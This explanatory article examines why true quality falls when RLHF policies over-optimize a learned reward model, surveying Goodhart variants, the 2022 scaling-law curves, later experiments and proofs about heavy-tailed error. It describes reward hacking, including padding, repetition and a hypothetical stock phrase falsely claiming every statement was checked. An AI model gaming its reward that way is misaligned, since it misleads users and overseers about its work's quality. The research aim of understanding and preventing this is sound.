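# Gradual regression or discovered exploits: why true quality falls when a reward model is over-optimized

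## The reward that rises while quality falls

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer. The developers then train the language model to score higher. The answers usually improve at first, but past some point they get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization. They have measured it many times but still disagree on what causes it.

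### From comparisons to a score

The model that does the scoring is the reward model. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a record of which one a person preferred. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard method from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons in which only the difference between two scores matters. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

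P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

When two answers have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training pushes the reward model to assign a high probability to the choices people made, and the penalty for each pair is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If a person preferred answer A but the reward model scores A one point behind, it gave that choice a 27% chance, and the penalty is 1.31. If A is one point ahead, the penalty drops to 0.31.

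The comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only for answers like the ones people saw. The model will score any text, but its scores for unfamiliar text are extrapolations.

### Two ways to optimize, and one measure of how far

The policy is the language model being optimized, and the initial policy is that model before optimization. The simplest optimization method, best-of-n, draws n answers to a prompt from the initial policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. In both methods, the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality the developers want.

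Researchers compare light and heavy optimization using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimized policy's outputs have moved from the initial policy's. To calculate it, they divide each answer's probability under the optimized policy by its probability under the initial policy, take the logarithm, and average over the answers the optimized policy gives. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

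Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, which the initial policy gives equally often. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only if all four draws are bad, which happens one time in 16. The good answer's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16 and the bad one's falls to 1/16, so the KL divergence is 15/16 × log(1.875) + 1/16 × log(0.125), or about 0.46 nats.

For best-of-n most of the literature uses a shortcut:

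KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this gives 0.64, while the true value is 0.46. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as an equality. In the two-answer case, which is their own example, the true value never passes log 2, about 0.69, however large n grows, while the formula climbs without limit. The error comes from drawing the same answer more than once. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is close to exact for long answers, where exact repeats are very rare.

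Because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with n, best-of-n needs many samples to move far from the initial policy. By the formula, 64 samples correspond to 3.2 nats, 1,000 samples to 5.9, and 60,000 samples to 10. According to OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law*, reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before true quality began to decline. However, reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so the measure is safest for comparing runs of one method.

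### Measuring the fall

To see quality fall, researchers need a second measure that is not being optimized. Human judgement is the obvious choice, but it is expensive because the effects are small and have to be measured repeatedly throughout the run. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This gold reward model labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy reward model. It later scores the optimized policy's answers, and this score, the gold reward, is treated as their true quality.

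Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this convenient setup has drawbacks. The two reward models may share errors, which would not show up as a gap between them. The setup also leaves out any difference between what human labellers mark as better and what they actually want.

In a typical run, both rewards rise at first. The gold reward then slows, peaks and declines, while the proxy reward keeps rising. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) give a current example in *Rubric Dropout* with a different kind of proxy, a cheap language model that grades answers against a written list of criteria. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions and, every 20 steps, had both the cheap judge and a stronger one grade its answers to a separate set of health prompts. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much, so it isn't used for training. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step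 240 and then slipped by a few points, while the cheap judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

If a judge is too harsh or too generous by a fixed amount, its whole curve moves up or down but keeps its shape, as Yang and colleagues point out. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes the same point about the proxy: if it equals true quality plus a constant, it ranks every answer correctly, and picking the top-ranked answer does no harm. With other errors in the proxy, true quality may rise and then fall, rise throughout, or decline from the start, depending on which answers the reward model overrates and whether optimization makes those answers more common.

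Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, whereas an over-optimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts.

### Goodhart's law

The general idea is older than language models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that an observed statistical regularity tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later.

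*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four mechanisms. In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link to the goal. For example, informative answers may tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. Most of the argument about reward models concerns the other two mechanisms, regressional and extremal Goodhart.

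Regressional Goodhart requires only that the measure be the goal plus a random error. The answers with the highest scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have favourable errors, because both raise the score. If quality and error are independent, with bell-shaped distributions of equal spread, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. Every inexact measure has this shortfall, but the gold reward can still rise despite it. Whether random error can make the gold reward fall depends on how often very large errors occur.

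Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization reaches cases where the measure has never been checked. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two causes. The measure may be a simplification that was accurate enough over the observed range, just as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. Or the world may work differently outside that range. For example, a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Gao and colleagues give length as an example for reward models. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher without limit, and a policy optimized against it will keep adding words after they stop helping.

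*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal failure as sharp, often with little or no warning. That description doesn't match the 2022 results well. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in true quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, yet the declines they measured were smooth enough to fit with simple curves.

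### Three candidate explanations

Three explanations of the fall are in play, and they do not line up neatly with the four variants.

- **Random error.** The reward model misjudges individual answers in no particular pattern, and optimization collects the answers it happens to overrate. This is regressional Goodhart.
- **Over-extended features.** Some property, such as length, detail or caution, makes answers better up to a point, and optimization carries it past that point.
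- **A few exploits.** The reward model badly overrates some identifiable pattern, such as a stock phrase or a fixed template, and the pattern spreads across answers to unrelated prompts.

An over-extended feature is a textbook case of extremal Goodhart. An exploit may be extremal too, but it can also be among the answers the initial policy already gives. Wahi notes that selection can make a rare error common, and that a small change in the policy can concentrate on a nearby exploit. Suppose the initial policy produces an exploit once in 1,000 answers. If a new policy always produces the exploit but is otherwise unchanged, its KL divergence from the initial policy is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. OpenAI's summarization policies were still improving at larger divergences than that.

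Suppose a user asks, "The leaves on my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do?" A good answer would say that overwatering is a common cause, and advise letting the top of the soil dry out and checking that the pot drains.

An answer favored because of random error in the reward model's score might say that yellow leaves mean too little light and that the plant needs a sunnier windowsill. It is short, plausible and somewhat worse than other answers the policy could have given. The reward model scored it too high for no identifiable reason, and the answer to the next prompt will have some unrelated flaw, or none.

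When the tendency to add detail is over-extended, the reader gets 900 words under nine headings: watering, drainage, light, feeding, soil acidity, and four kinds of pest. Every statement may be true. Earlier in the optimization, the same tendency turned a curt "water it less" into a useful paragraph, but further optimization kept adding detail.

An answer that exploits the reward model might offer one vague line about plant care and then close with "I have carefully checked every statement above for accuracy." The same sentence would appear in answers about tax returns and chess. Deleting it would sharply lower the proxy reward without making the answer any less useful to the reader.

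Real samples will be harder to classify. For example, padding an answer with repeated sentences takes length too far, but it is also a recognizable trick. A single bad answer also cannot show which explanation is right, because random error and an exploit differ mainly in whether the same flaw recurs.

Recent authors disagree about how much is already known. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats overoptimization as the combined result of padding, flattery and fabricated reasoning. This is an interpretation of other people's findings, and the survey doesn't measure how much each behaviour contributes to any particular fall in quality. Lambert lists similar symptoms, including repetition and hedging, but says that which errors in training produce them is an open research question.

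### What depends on the answer

The remedy depends on the kind of error. If the errors are random quirks of a limited set of comparisons, more comparisons should shrink them, and Gao and colleagues found that more data gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. But this doesn't show that the errors are random, because extra data would also help against an over-extended feature if some of the new pairs contained answers that were too long. It would help much less against an exploit that hardly ever appears in the pairs. To correct that, people would have to judge answers from the optimized policy itself.

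Early stopping makes the most sense when the decline is gradual and begins at about the same point for most prompts. Most RLHF systems already include something similar, a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually its starting point. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Stopping works against an exploit only if it happens before the exploit has spread, and it also prevents any further improvement in the unaffected answers.

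A specific repair, such as a penalty on a stock phrase or a correction for length, does not help against random error, which has no specific pattern to correct. It could be the easiest fix for an exploit, but someone must first spot the pattern. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) observes that existing defences typically either depend on knowing the false cue in advance or correct it once without monitoring what happens afterwards. Another exploit may then emerge. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes how correcting a reward model for one bias, such as length, can shift the optimization pressure onto other features that correlate with it.

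The cause also affects whether a developer who has seen the gold reward change smoothly for 6 nats can predict how it will change over the seventh. Extending the curve is reasonable if the cause is random error with a stable distribution or a feature that grows steadily. But even a smooth curve doesn't reveal an exploit that the policy has not yet found, and the policy may find one with further optimization.

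## The 2022 curves and the single question printed beneath them

Gao and colleagues tested this kind of prediction. They chose a formula for best-of-n after seeing results up to about 6 nats, then extended the experiment to 10 nats, and the formula still fit. Later papers still take their curves as a starting point. However, the paper prints the answers to only one question, so readers can see how far quality fell but very little of what the worse answers looked like.

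### The set-up

The prompts and models came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make its GPT-3 models follow instructions. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller ones, but left them out because they did barely better than chance.

The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold reward model labelled 100,000 of these pairs. The researchers held back a tenth of them for testing. The label always favoured the answer with the higher gold score, however small the difference, so the labels had none of the noise that arises when human labellers disagree with each other or with themselves. Any random error in a proxy must therefore have come from the limited number of comparisons and from the proxy's own training.

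The researchers then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, once with best-of-n and once with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Most runs had no KL penalty. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy's average score was zero, and scaled the gold reward so that one unit was one standard deviation.

Best-of-n results are noisy if each prompt gets only one batch of n answers. Gao and colleagues instead drew a large set of answers and averaged over every possible batch of size n within it. For example, four answers can form six pairs. The answer with the highest proxy reward is selected from three of those pairs, the next from two, the third from one and the last from none, so the best-of-2 estimate is an average of the gold scores with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. Each point on a best-of-n curve is the average of such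 estimates over many prompts.

### Two formulas

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The fitted curves are:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward climbs, and β sets how strongly the climb weakens and reverses as d grows. Both values vary with the method and the proxy.

If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for some best-of-n run, the gold reward peaks at 0.8 when d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples per prompt. At 9 nats, which takes about 22,000 samples, it falls to 0.6. It returns to zero, the initial policy's level, only at 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples.

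So a run can be well past its peak and still give better answers than the policy it started from. In the best-of-n formula, gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the coefficients. A best-of-n run that stops at 10 nats therefore ends below its starting gold reward only if it peaked before 2.5 nats, which corresponds to an n of about 32. For reinforcement learning, the multiple is e², or about 7.4.

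The best-of-n formula is better supported than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, before they collected data up to n = 60,000. They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several, and it can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixed this defect, but the resulting formula extrapolated much worse.

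The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every proxy size, and only β changed, decreasing as the proxy grew. This let the researchers predict the peak gold reward for a given proxy size. They found no equally simple rule for the number of comparisons, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing.

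The size of the policy made less difference than expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same.

### Reading causes into α and β

Gao and colleagues linked each coefficient to a kind of Goodhart failure. The proxy reward rose roughly in proportion to d, while the gold reward at first rose with a shallower slope, α. They interpreted the difference between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart. They attributed β mostly to extremal Goodhart, because the simplest kinds of random error could not have made the gold reward fall. On this reading, the smaller β of larger proxies means that larger reward models are more reliable on unfamiliar answers.

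The reading leads to a prediction about developers who collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model several times during a run. If there are k rounds, each covering a distance d/k with the same α and β, the gold reward comes to

d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term contains β but not α, so retraining should reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. Taken literally, the formula also implies that four rounds would quadruple the highest attainable gold reward, which is hard to believe. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and they left the assumption of constant coefficients for others to test.

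The paper's own results weaken the interpretation of α, which compares α with the slope of the proxy reward. The proxy reward did not follow a straight line closely. For best-of-n it bent slightly downwards, and the researchers never found a formula that fitted it well.

Leo Gao also summarized the paper on the forum LessWrong. One reader doubted the whole scheme and could not see why the different Goodhart effects "should be so neatly seperable". The reply conceded much of this. It defended a clean separation only for the part of regressional Goodhart that meets the assumptions of the paper's proof, which require the error to be independent, well-behaved noise, and called the rest "a bit blurry".

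Recent mathematics favours the reader. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, took sets of texts that several people had rated, such as summaries and translations, and gradually shifted probability towards the texts with higher proxy scores. They proved that for small shifts, under mild conditions, the change in human-rated quality is approximately

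A√KL + B·KL

This is the 2022 best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here both coefficients can be calculated before any optimization. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy score and quality, times the standard deviation of quality. Anything that weakens the correlation lowers A, whether random noise or a consistent preference for long answers, so a shallow initial slope doesn't measure random error alone.

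If almost any proxy gives this form under gentle optimization, the shape of the early curve is also weak evidence about the errors behind it. Choi and colleagues checked their forecasts mainly up to 0.1 nats and in some cases up to 0.2, which is about as far as best-of-2 goes. They also warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, not that it will later fall. Their proof does not explain why the 2022 formula still worked at 10 nats, far outside the range they checked.

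### One riddle at ten sample sizes

The appendix to the 2022 paper shows what best-of-n returned for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" when it selected answers using a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters.

| n | Answer, shortened | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels, clams and moisture | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that is having trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
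| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100, 300 and 1,000 | A tornado, with its swirling air and sharp debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 and 10,000 | A bore hole, drilled to explore rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer, a sponge, appeared at n = 10, but by n = 30 an answer that makes little sense had replaced it. The proxy reward rose with every change of answer, while the gold reward rose, fell and rose again.

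The later answers are fluent and wrong. None of them repeats itself, they share no stock phrase, and they don't get steadily longer, since the longest answer is the one at n = 1. This is roughly what random error would look like, with a different mistake each time.

The answers show one faint pattern. The tornado, the bore hole and the pothole are all described in sentences of the form "A … is a …", and the vocabulary has become rather technical. Perhaps the proxy scored anything that sounded like an encyclopedia entry too highly, which would be an over-extended feature. But a definition is also a natural way to answer a "What is" question. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing whether the same style took over in answers to requests for poems or recipes.

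The gold reward model scored the wrong answer, the pothole, higher (0.55) than the right one, the sponge (0.48). By the paper's measure, the final answer to this question is therefore the best one, and there is no overoptimization. But a person reading the table would say that quality peaked at n = 10 and never recovered.

The table shows that best-of-n can select bad answers from tens of thousands of samples without selecting anything that looks like a trick, but it can't show how common this was. If one answer in 20 had used an exploit, a single question would probably not have revealed it. Each row is also a single draw, without the averaging over batches that smooths the plotted curves. According to the caption, individual questions follow a less clean trend than the average.

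Above all, the table covers only best-of-n, which can return only answers that the initial policy wrote. Reinforcement learning can make the policy write text that it would almost never have written before. The 2022 runs went much further from the initial policy with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, but the paper includes none of the answers that reinforcement learning produced.

A LessWrong reader asked whether the answers had changed noticeably as optimization went on. The reply cited the example in the appendix and added that "we didn't do a lot of qualitative analysis". So Gao and colleagues were arguing from the shape of the curves and from theory when they attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They mention that in other experiments they saw policies give very long answers where short ones would have been better.

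Another comment in leogao's thread shows how little we can learn from an average. At the same KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. The commenter concluded that the two kinds of run had produced different policies that the gold reward model happened to rate the same. The reply's guess was that the penalized runs, which take many more steps to reach the same KL divergence, "do something weird" in those extra steps.

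### Where the fall has appeared since

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with public models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, as before. Under best-of-n, with up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), the fall was hard to see until the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. This could mean that random error causes the fall, but wrong labels make a reward model worse in every respect, and could just as well cause the fall by leaving the model more dependent on crude cues such as length.

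Their average curves also hid differences between reward models. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical data, varying only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. Best-of-n overoptimized some of the five but not others. The proxy with the worst error on held-out comparisons was among those not overoptimized, so ordinary validation would not have identified the bad ones.

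Better reward models can delay the fall in true quality, perhaps beyond the range that anyone tests. *APLOT* (2025) proposes a new way to train them and reports that the score from a 27-billion-parameter gold reward model rose steadily over the entire best-of-n range.

Other researchers have replaced the gold reward model with tests of correctness, which avoids the pothole problem. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had many published reward models choose among up to 32 answers. On a set of programming problems, many of the models chose worse answers as the number of samples grew, even though 32 samples amount to only 2.5 nats. Length may have contributed. In pairs of correct and incorrect programs, a simple verbosity baseline chose the correct one only 31% of the time, so a reward model with even a mild preference for length would have been at a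 disadvantage.

The steepest falls are in *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026), which used a language model with 3 billion parameters and up to 512 samples. On school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and ended at 71.5%. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

Yu and colleagues print an answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. The answer solves a laundry problem in numbered steps but mistakenly halves David's laundry instead of Sarah's. It also omits the closing line that the prompt had requested for the final number. If the scoring counted answers without that line as wrong, some of the measured fall comes from missing lines rather than worse reasoning.

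They also tried to identify the answers that the reward model was overrating. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy, and treated answers with a large prediction error as unusual. Penalizing unusual answers raised the final accuracy on the mathematics problems from 71.5% to 81.1%. Choosing the most ordinary answer and ignoring the reward gave 80.3%. The harmful errors were apparently concentrated in unusual answers, as extremal Goodhart would predict, though an answer without the required last line would also count as unusual.

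### What a single peak can and cannot tell

Best-of-n tends to produce curves with a single peak, so the peak alone doesn't show which mechanism made true quality fall. If u is the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer, best-of-n gives that answer a weight proportional to u^(n−1). As n grows, the weight moves steadily towards the top of the ranking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that under certain conditions the true reward then has at most one turning point, either a peak or a trough. Several kinds of error could produce the same single peak by making the top-ranked answers worse than those just below them.

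The height of the peak has turned out to be more predictable. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how the gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, a question the 2022 paper had left open. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The peak gain grew as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit was very close, although for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fit almost as well. Growth is slow under either formula, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40% and roughly doubles the logarithm itself.

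Aouad and colleagues derive the rule from a model in which each answer's quality is an independent draw from a bell-shaped distribution. The comparisons contain limited information about which answers are best, and once the policy has used it up, further optimization gains nothing. The model includes no exploits and no features such as length. It limits the gain but doesn't make the gold reward fall after the peak, so its success with peak heights doesn't favour any of the three explanations.

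### Later samples look different

Coste and colleagues printed answers from both optimization methods, which Gao and colleagues had not done. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, best-of-n with a single reward model named the right airport but added an irrelevant claim about a direct flight from San Francisco. Like the answer to the riddle, this one is fluent and has a flaw of no particular kind. The policy trained by reinforcement learning also named the right airport, but then called it a hub about a dozen times in nearly identical sentences. Its answer to a request for an analogy about cloud computing repeats itself in much the same way. Coste and colleagues concluded that long answers received a high proxy reward regardless of content.

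Two prompts are still very few, but they suggest that the riddle is a poor guide to the 2022 reinforcement learning runs, where the policy could have learned to repeat itself without anyone seeing it in the curves.

A shared pattern can even be present while the gold reward is at its highest. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories and picked the better one, and their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes. The researchers measured quality in Elo points, the units used for chess ratings. From peak to final step, policies lost an average of 60 points when the proxy gave its verdict directly and 130 when it reasoned first. With the reasoning proxies, the largest policy also peaked much earlier than the smaller ones, at about step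 130, compared with step 320 for the next largest. Gao and colleagues had found in 2022 that policy size hardly mattered, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps.

Raychev and colleagues then looked at the stories and found that, in one run, 94% began with the same line at the point where the gold judge rated the policy highest. The gold judge compares two stories at a time, so it cannot detect that nearly all the others open the same way.

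## What random error can and cannot cause

Gao and colleagues attributed the fall to extremal Goodhart partly by elimination, because they could prove that the simplest random error never makes quality fall. The proof is sound but applies only to error with a convenient distribution. Random error with a different distribution can make quality rise and then fall, but no random error can push average quality below its starting level.

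Write the proxy reward of an answer as

U = V + X

where V is the answer's true quality and X is the reward model's error. "Random" here means that X is independent of V. Among the initial policy's answers to a prompt, knowing how good an answer is gives no clue to how badly the reward model has misjudged it. To keep the formulas short, measure V and X from their averages, so that both have a mean of zero.

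### Bell-shaped error

Suppose V and X both have normal (bell-shaped) distributions, and let

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Now consider the quantity V − kU. Its covariance with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(X)), which is zero. For normal variables like these, zero covariance implies independence, so V − kU averages zero at every proxy score. Therefore

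expected V at a given U = kU

Gao and colleagues proved this identity in an appendix, along with an approximate version for error that stays within narrow limits. Each extra point of proxy reward adds k points of quality. Since k lies between 0 and 1, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than proxy reward.

If V and X both have a standard deviation of 1, then k is 1/2. Best-of-100 returns answers with an average proxy reward of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. Best-of-10,000 raises these to 5.4 and 2.7, which also widens the shortfall. Even with a terrible reward model, whose error has nine times the variance of quality, average quality still rises from 0.8 at 100 samples to 1.2 at 10,000.

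Error of this kind can make true quality rise less than the reward model's score, but it cannot make true quality fall. Because the gold reward did fall in the 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues noted that either the error violated the assumptions of the proof or another kind of Goodhart failure was involved.

The result doesn't require quality to be normally distributed. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with normal error, the slope of expected quality at any proxy score equals the variance of quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error. Variances can't be negative, so expected quality never falls as the score rises. The paper extends this result to all log-concave error, meaning error whose probability density has a logarithm that never bends upwards. For any error that isn't log-concave, some mix of good and bad answers will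 make expected quality fall as the score rises over part of the range.

### Heavy tails

Suppose half the answers to a prompt are good, with a quality of 1, and half are bad, with a quality of 0. One answer scores 10. The reward model overrated it by 9 if it is good and by 10 if it is bad. The chance that it is good depends only on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

With normal error of standard deviation 1, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times rarer than an error of 9, so the answer is almost certainly good. With a heavy-tailed distribution, whose extreme values are more common than any exponential decay allows, the two errors may be almost equally likely. The table shows the chance that an answer is good under three error distributions: the normal, the Laplace, which falls off exponentially on both sides, and Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed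 distribution.

| Proxy score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73% | 51% |

In the last column, quality rises and then falls, although the error is unrelated to quality. A moderately high score is good evidence of a good answer, but an extremely high score is evidence only of a very large error.

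Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. They considered all answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and heavy-tailed, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of these answers tends to its starting mean as the threshold goes to infinity. Almost every answer above a very high threshold is there because of a huge error. Small differences in quality hardly affect whether an answer clears the threshold, so the answers that do are, on average, about as good as unselected ones.

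Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. In most cases they set the standard deviation of quality to twice that of the error, so the proxy was fairly good. With normally distributed error, quality rose throughout. In five of the six combinations they tried with moderately heavy-tailed error, quality began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 samples, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats. This is well within the range of the 2022 experiments, so the theory alone can't rule out heavy-tailed random error as the cause of the best-of-n declines.

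*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) found the same pattern in a separate analysis, which assumed that quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and that the error has a power-law tail. As optimization increased, quality rose, then fell sharply back to its value without optimization. In the plotted case, the correlation between proxy and quality is about 0.99999 before selection. A correlation averages over ordinary answers, so it can be nearly perfect even when the highest scores are useless.

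The decline may also begin too late for anyone to see it. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 samples, quality clearly declined when the error followed a t-distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, which makes the distribution close to normal, quality was still rising at 512 samples. In theory, it must eventually return to its starting mean in that case too.

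### High reward at almost no KL divergence

Heavy-tailed errors also undermine the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model judges accurately. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. If a policy behaves like the initial policy 99% of the time and otherwise gives an answer with an error above 1,000, its average proxy reward rises by about 10 or more, yet its KL divergence is only about 0.15 nats. If it instead gives an answer with an error above 100,000 once in 10,000 times, the reward again rises by about 10 or more, and the KL divergence is only 0.0024 nats.

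Kwa and colleagues proved that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and an arbitrarily low KL divergence from the initial policy. If quality itself has a light tail, such a policy is on average hardly better than the initial one. With normally distributed scores, a KL divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations, so a gain of 10 standard deviations would require at least 50 nats. Aouad and colleagues prove the √(2K) bound for the gold reward in their own model.

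The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues describe them as one family of high-scoring policies among others and say the outcome depends on the training dynamics. Best-of-n is less exposed to this problem. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy tails, the proxy reward from best-of-n can grow no faster than a power of log n. True quality can still drift back to its starting mean as n increases.

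### Why quality cannot end below its start

A reader on the AI Alignment Forum, where the work first appeared as *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started is not very bad. The reply was that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses a skill completely but does no worse than chance, and that a worse outcome is impossible if error and quality are independent.

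The proof covers any method that reweights the initial policy's answers in favour of higher proxy scores. Such a method multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w(U), which averages 1 and never decreases as the proxy score U rises. Best-of-n sampling, keeping only the answers above a threshold, and exactly maximizing reward minus a KL penalty all do this. In the last case, the weights grow exponentially with the score.

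1. Hold the error fixed at some value x, and draw two qualities v and v′ independently. The better answer has the higher score, so its weight is at least as large. Hence (v − v′)(w(v + x) − w(v′ + x)) is never negative.
2. Average this product over both draws. The result is twice the covariance of V and w(V + x), so that covariance can't be negative: E[V·w(V + x)] ≥ E[V]·E[w(V + x)], where E denotes the average over the initial policy's answers.
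3. Because X is independent of V, quality has the same distribution whatever the error, so the inequality survives averaging over x: E[V·w(U)] ≥ E[V]·E[w(U)] = E[V].

The left side of the last line is the average quality after optimization, and the right side is the average quality before it. The proof assumes only that the averages exist, not that the tails have any particular shape.

So if the gold reward falls below its starting level under this kind of optimization, the error must depend on the quality of the answer, either directly or through something in the answer's content. If the fall stops above the starting level, the error could be dependent or independent. When the 2022 formulas are extended far enough, the β term takes the gold reward below zero without limit, which independent error could never do. A reward model that ends up anti-correlated with human preferences, as one did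 in OpenAI's work on summarization, is weaker evidence of dependence, because El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that independent power-law error can make proxy reward and quality negatively correlated among the highest-scoring answers.

However, error can follow a pattern and still be statistically independent of quality. Suppose a reward model overrates any answer that contains a stock sentence. If the sentence is equally common in good and bad answers and does no harm itself, the error is independent of quality and the proof applies. If the sentence tends to replace useful content, the error depends on quality and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof separates error that favours worse answers from error that doesn't, and an exploit can produce either kind.

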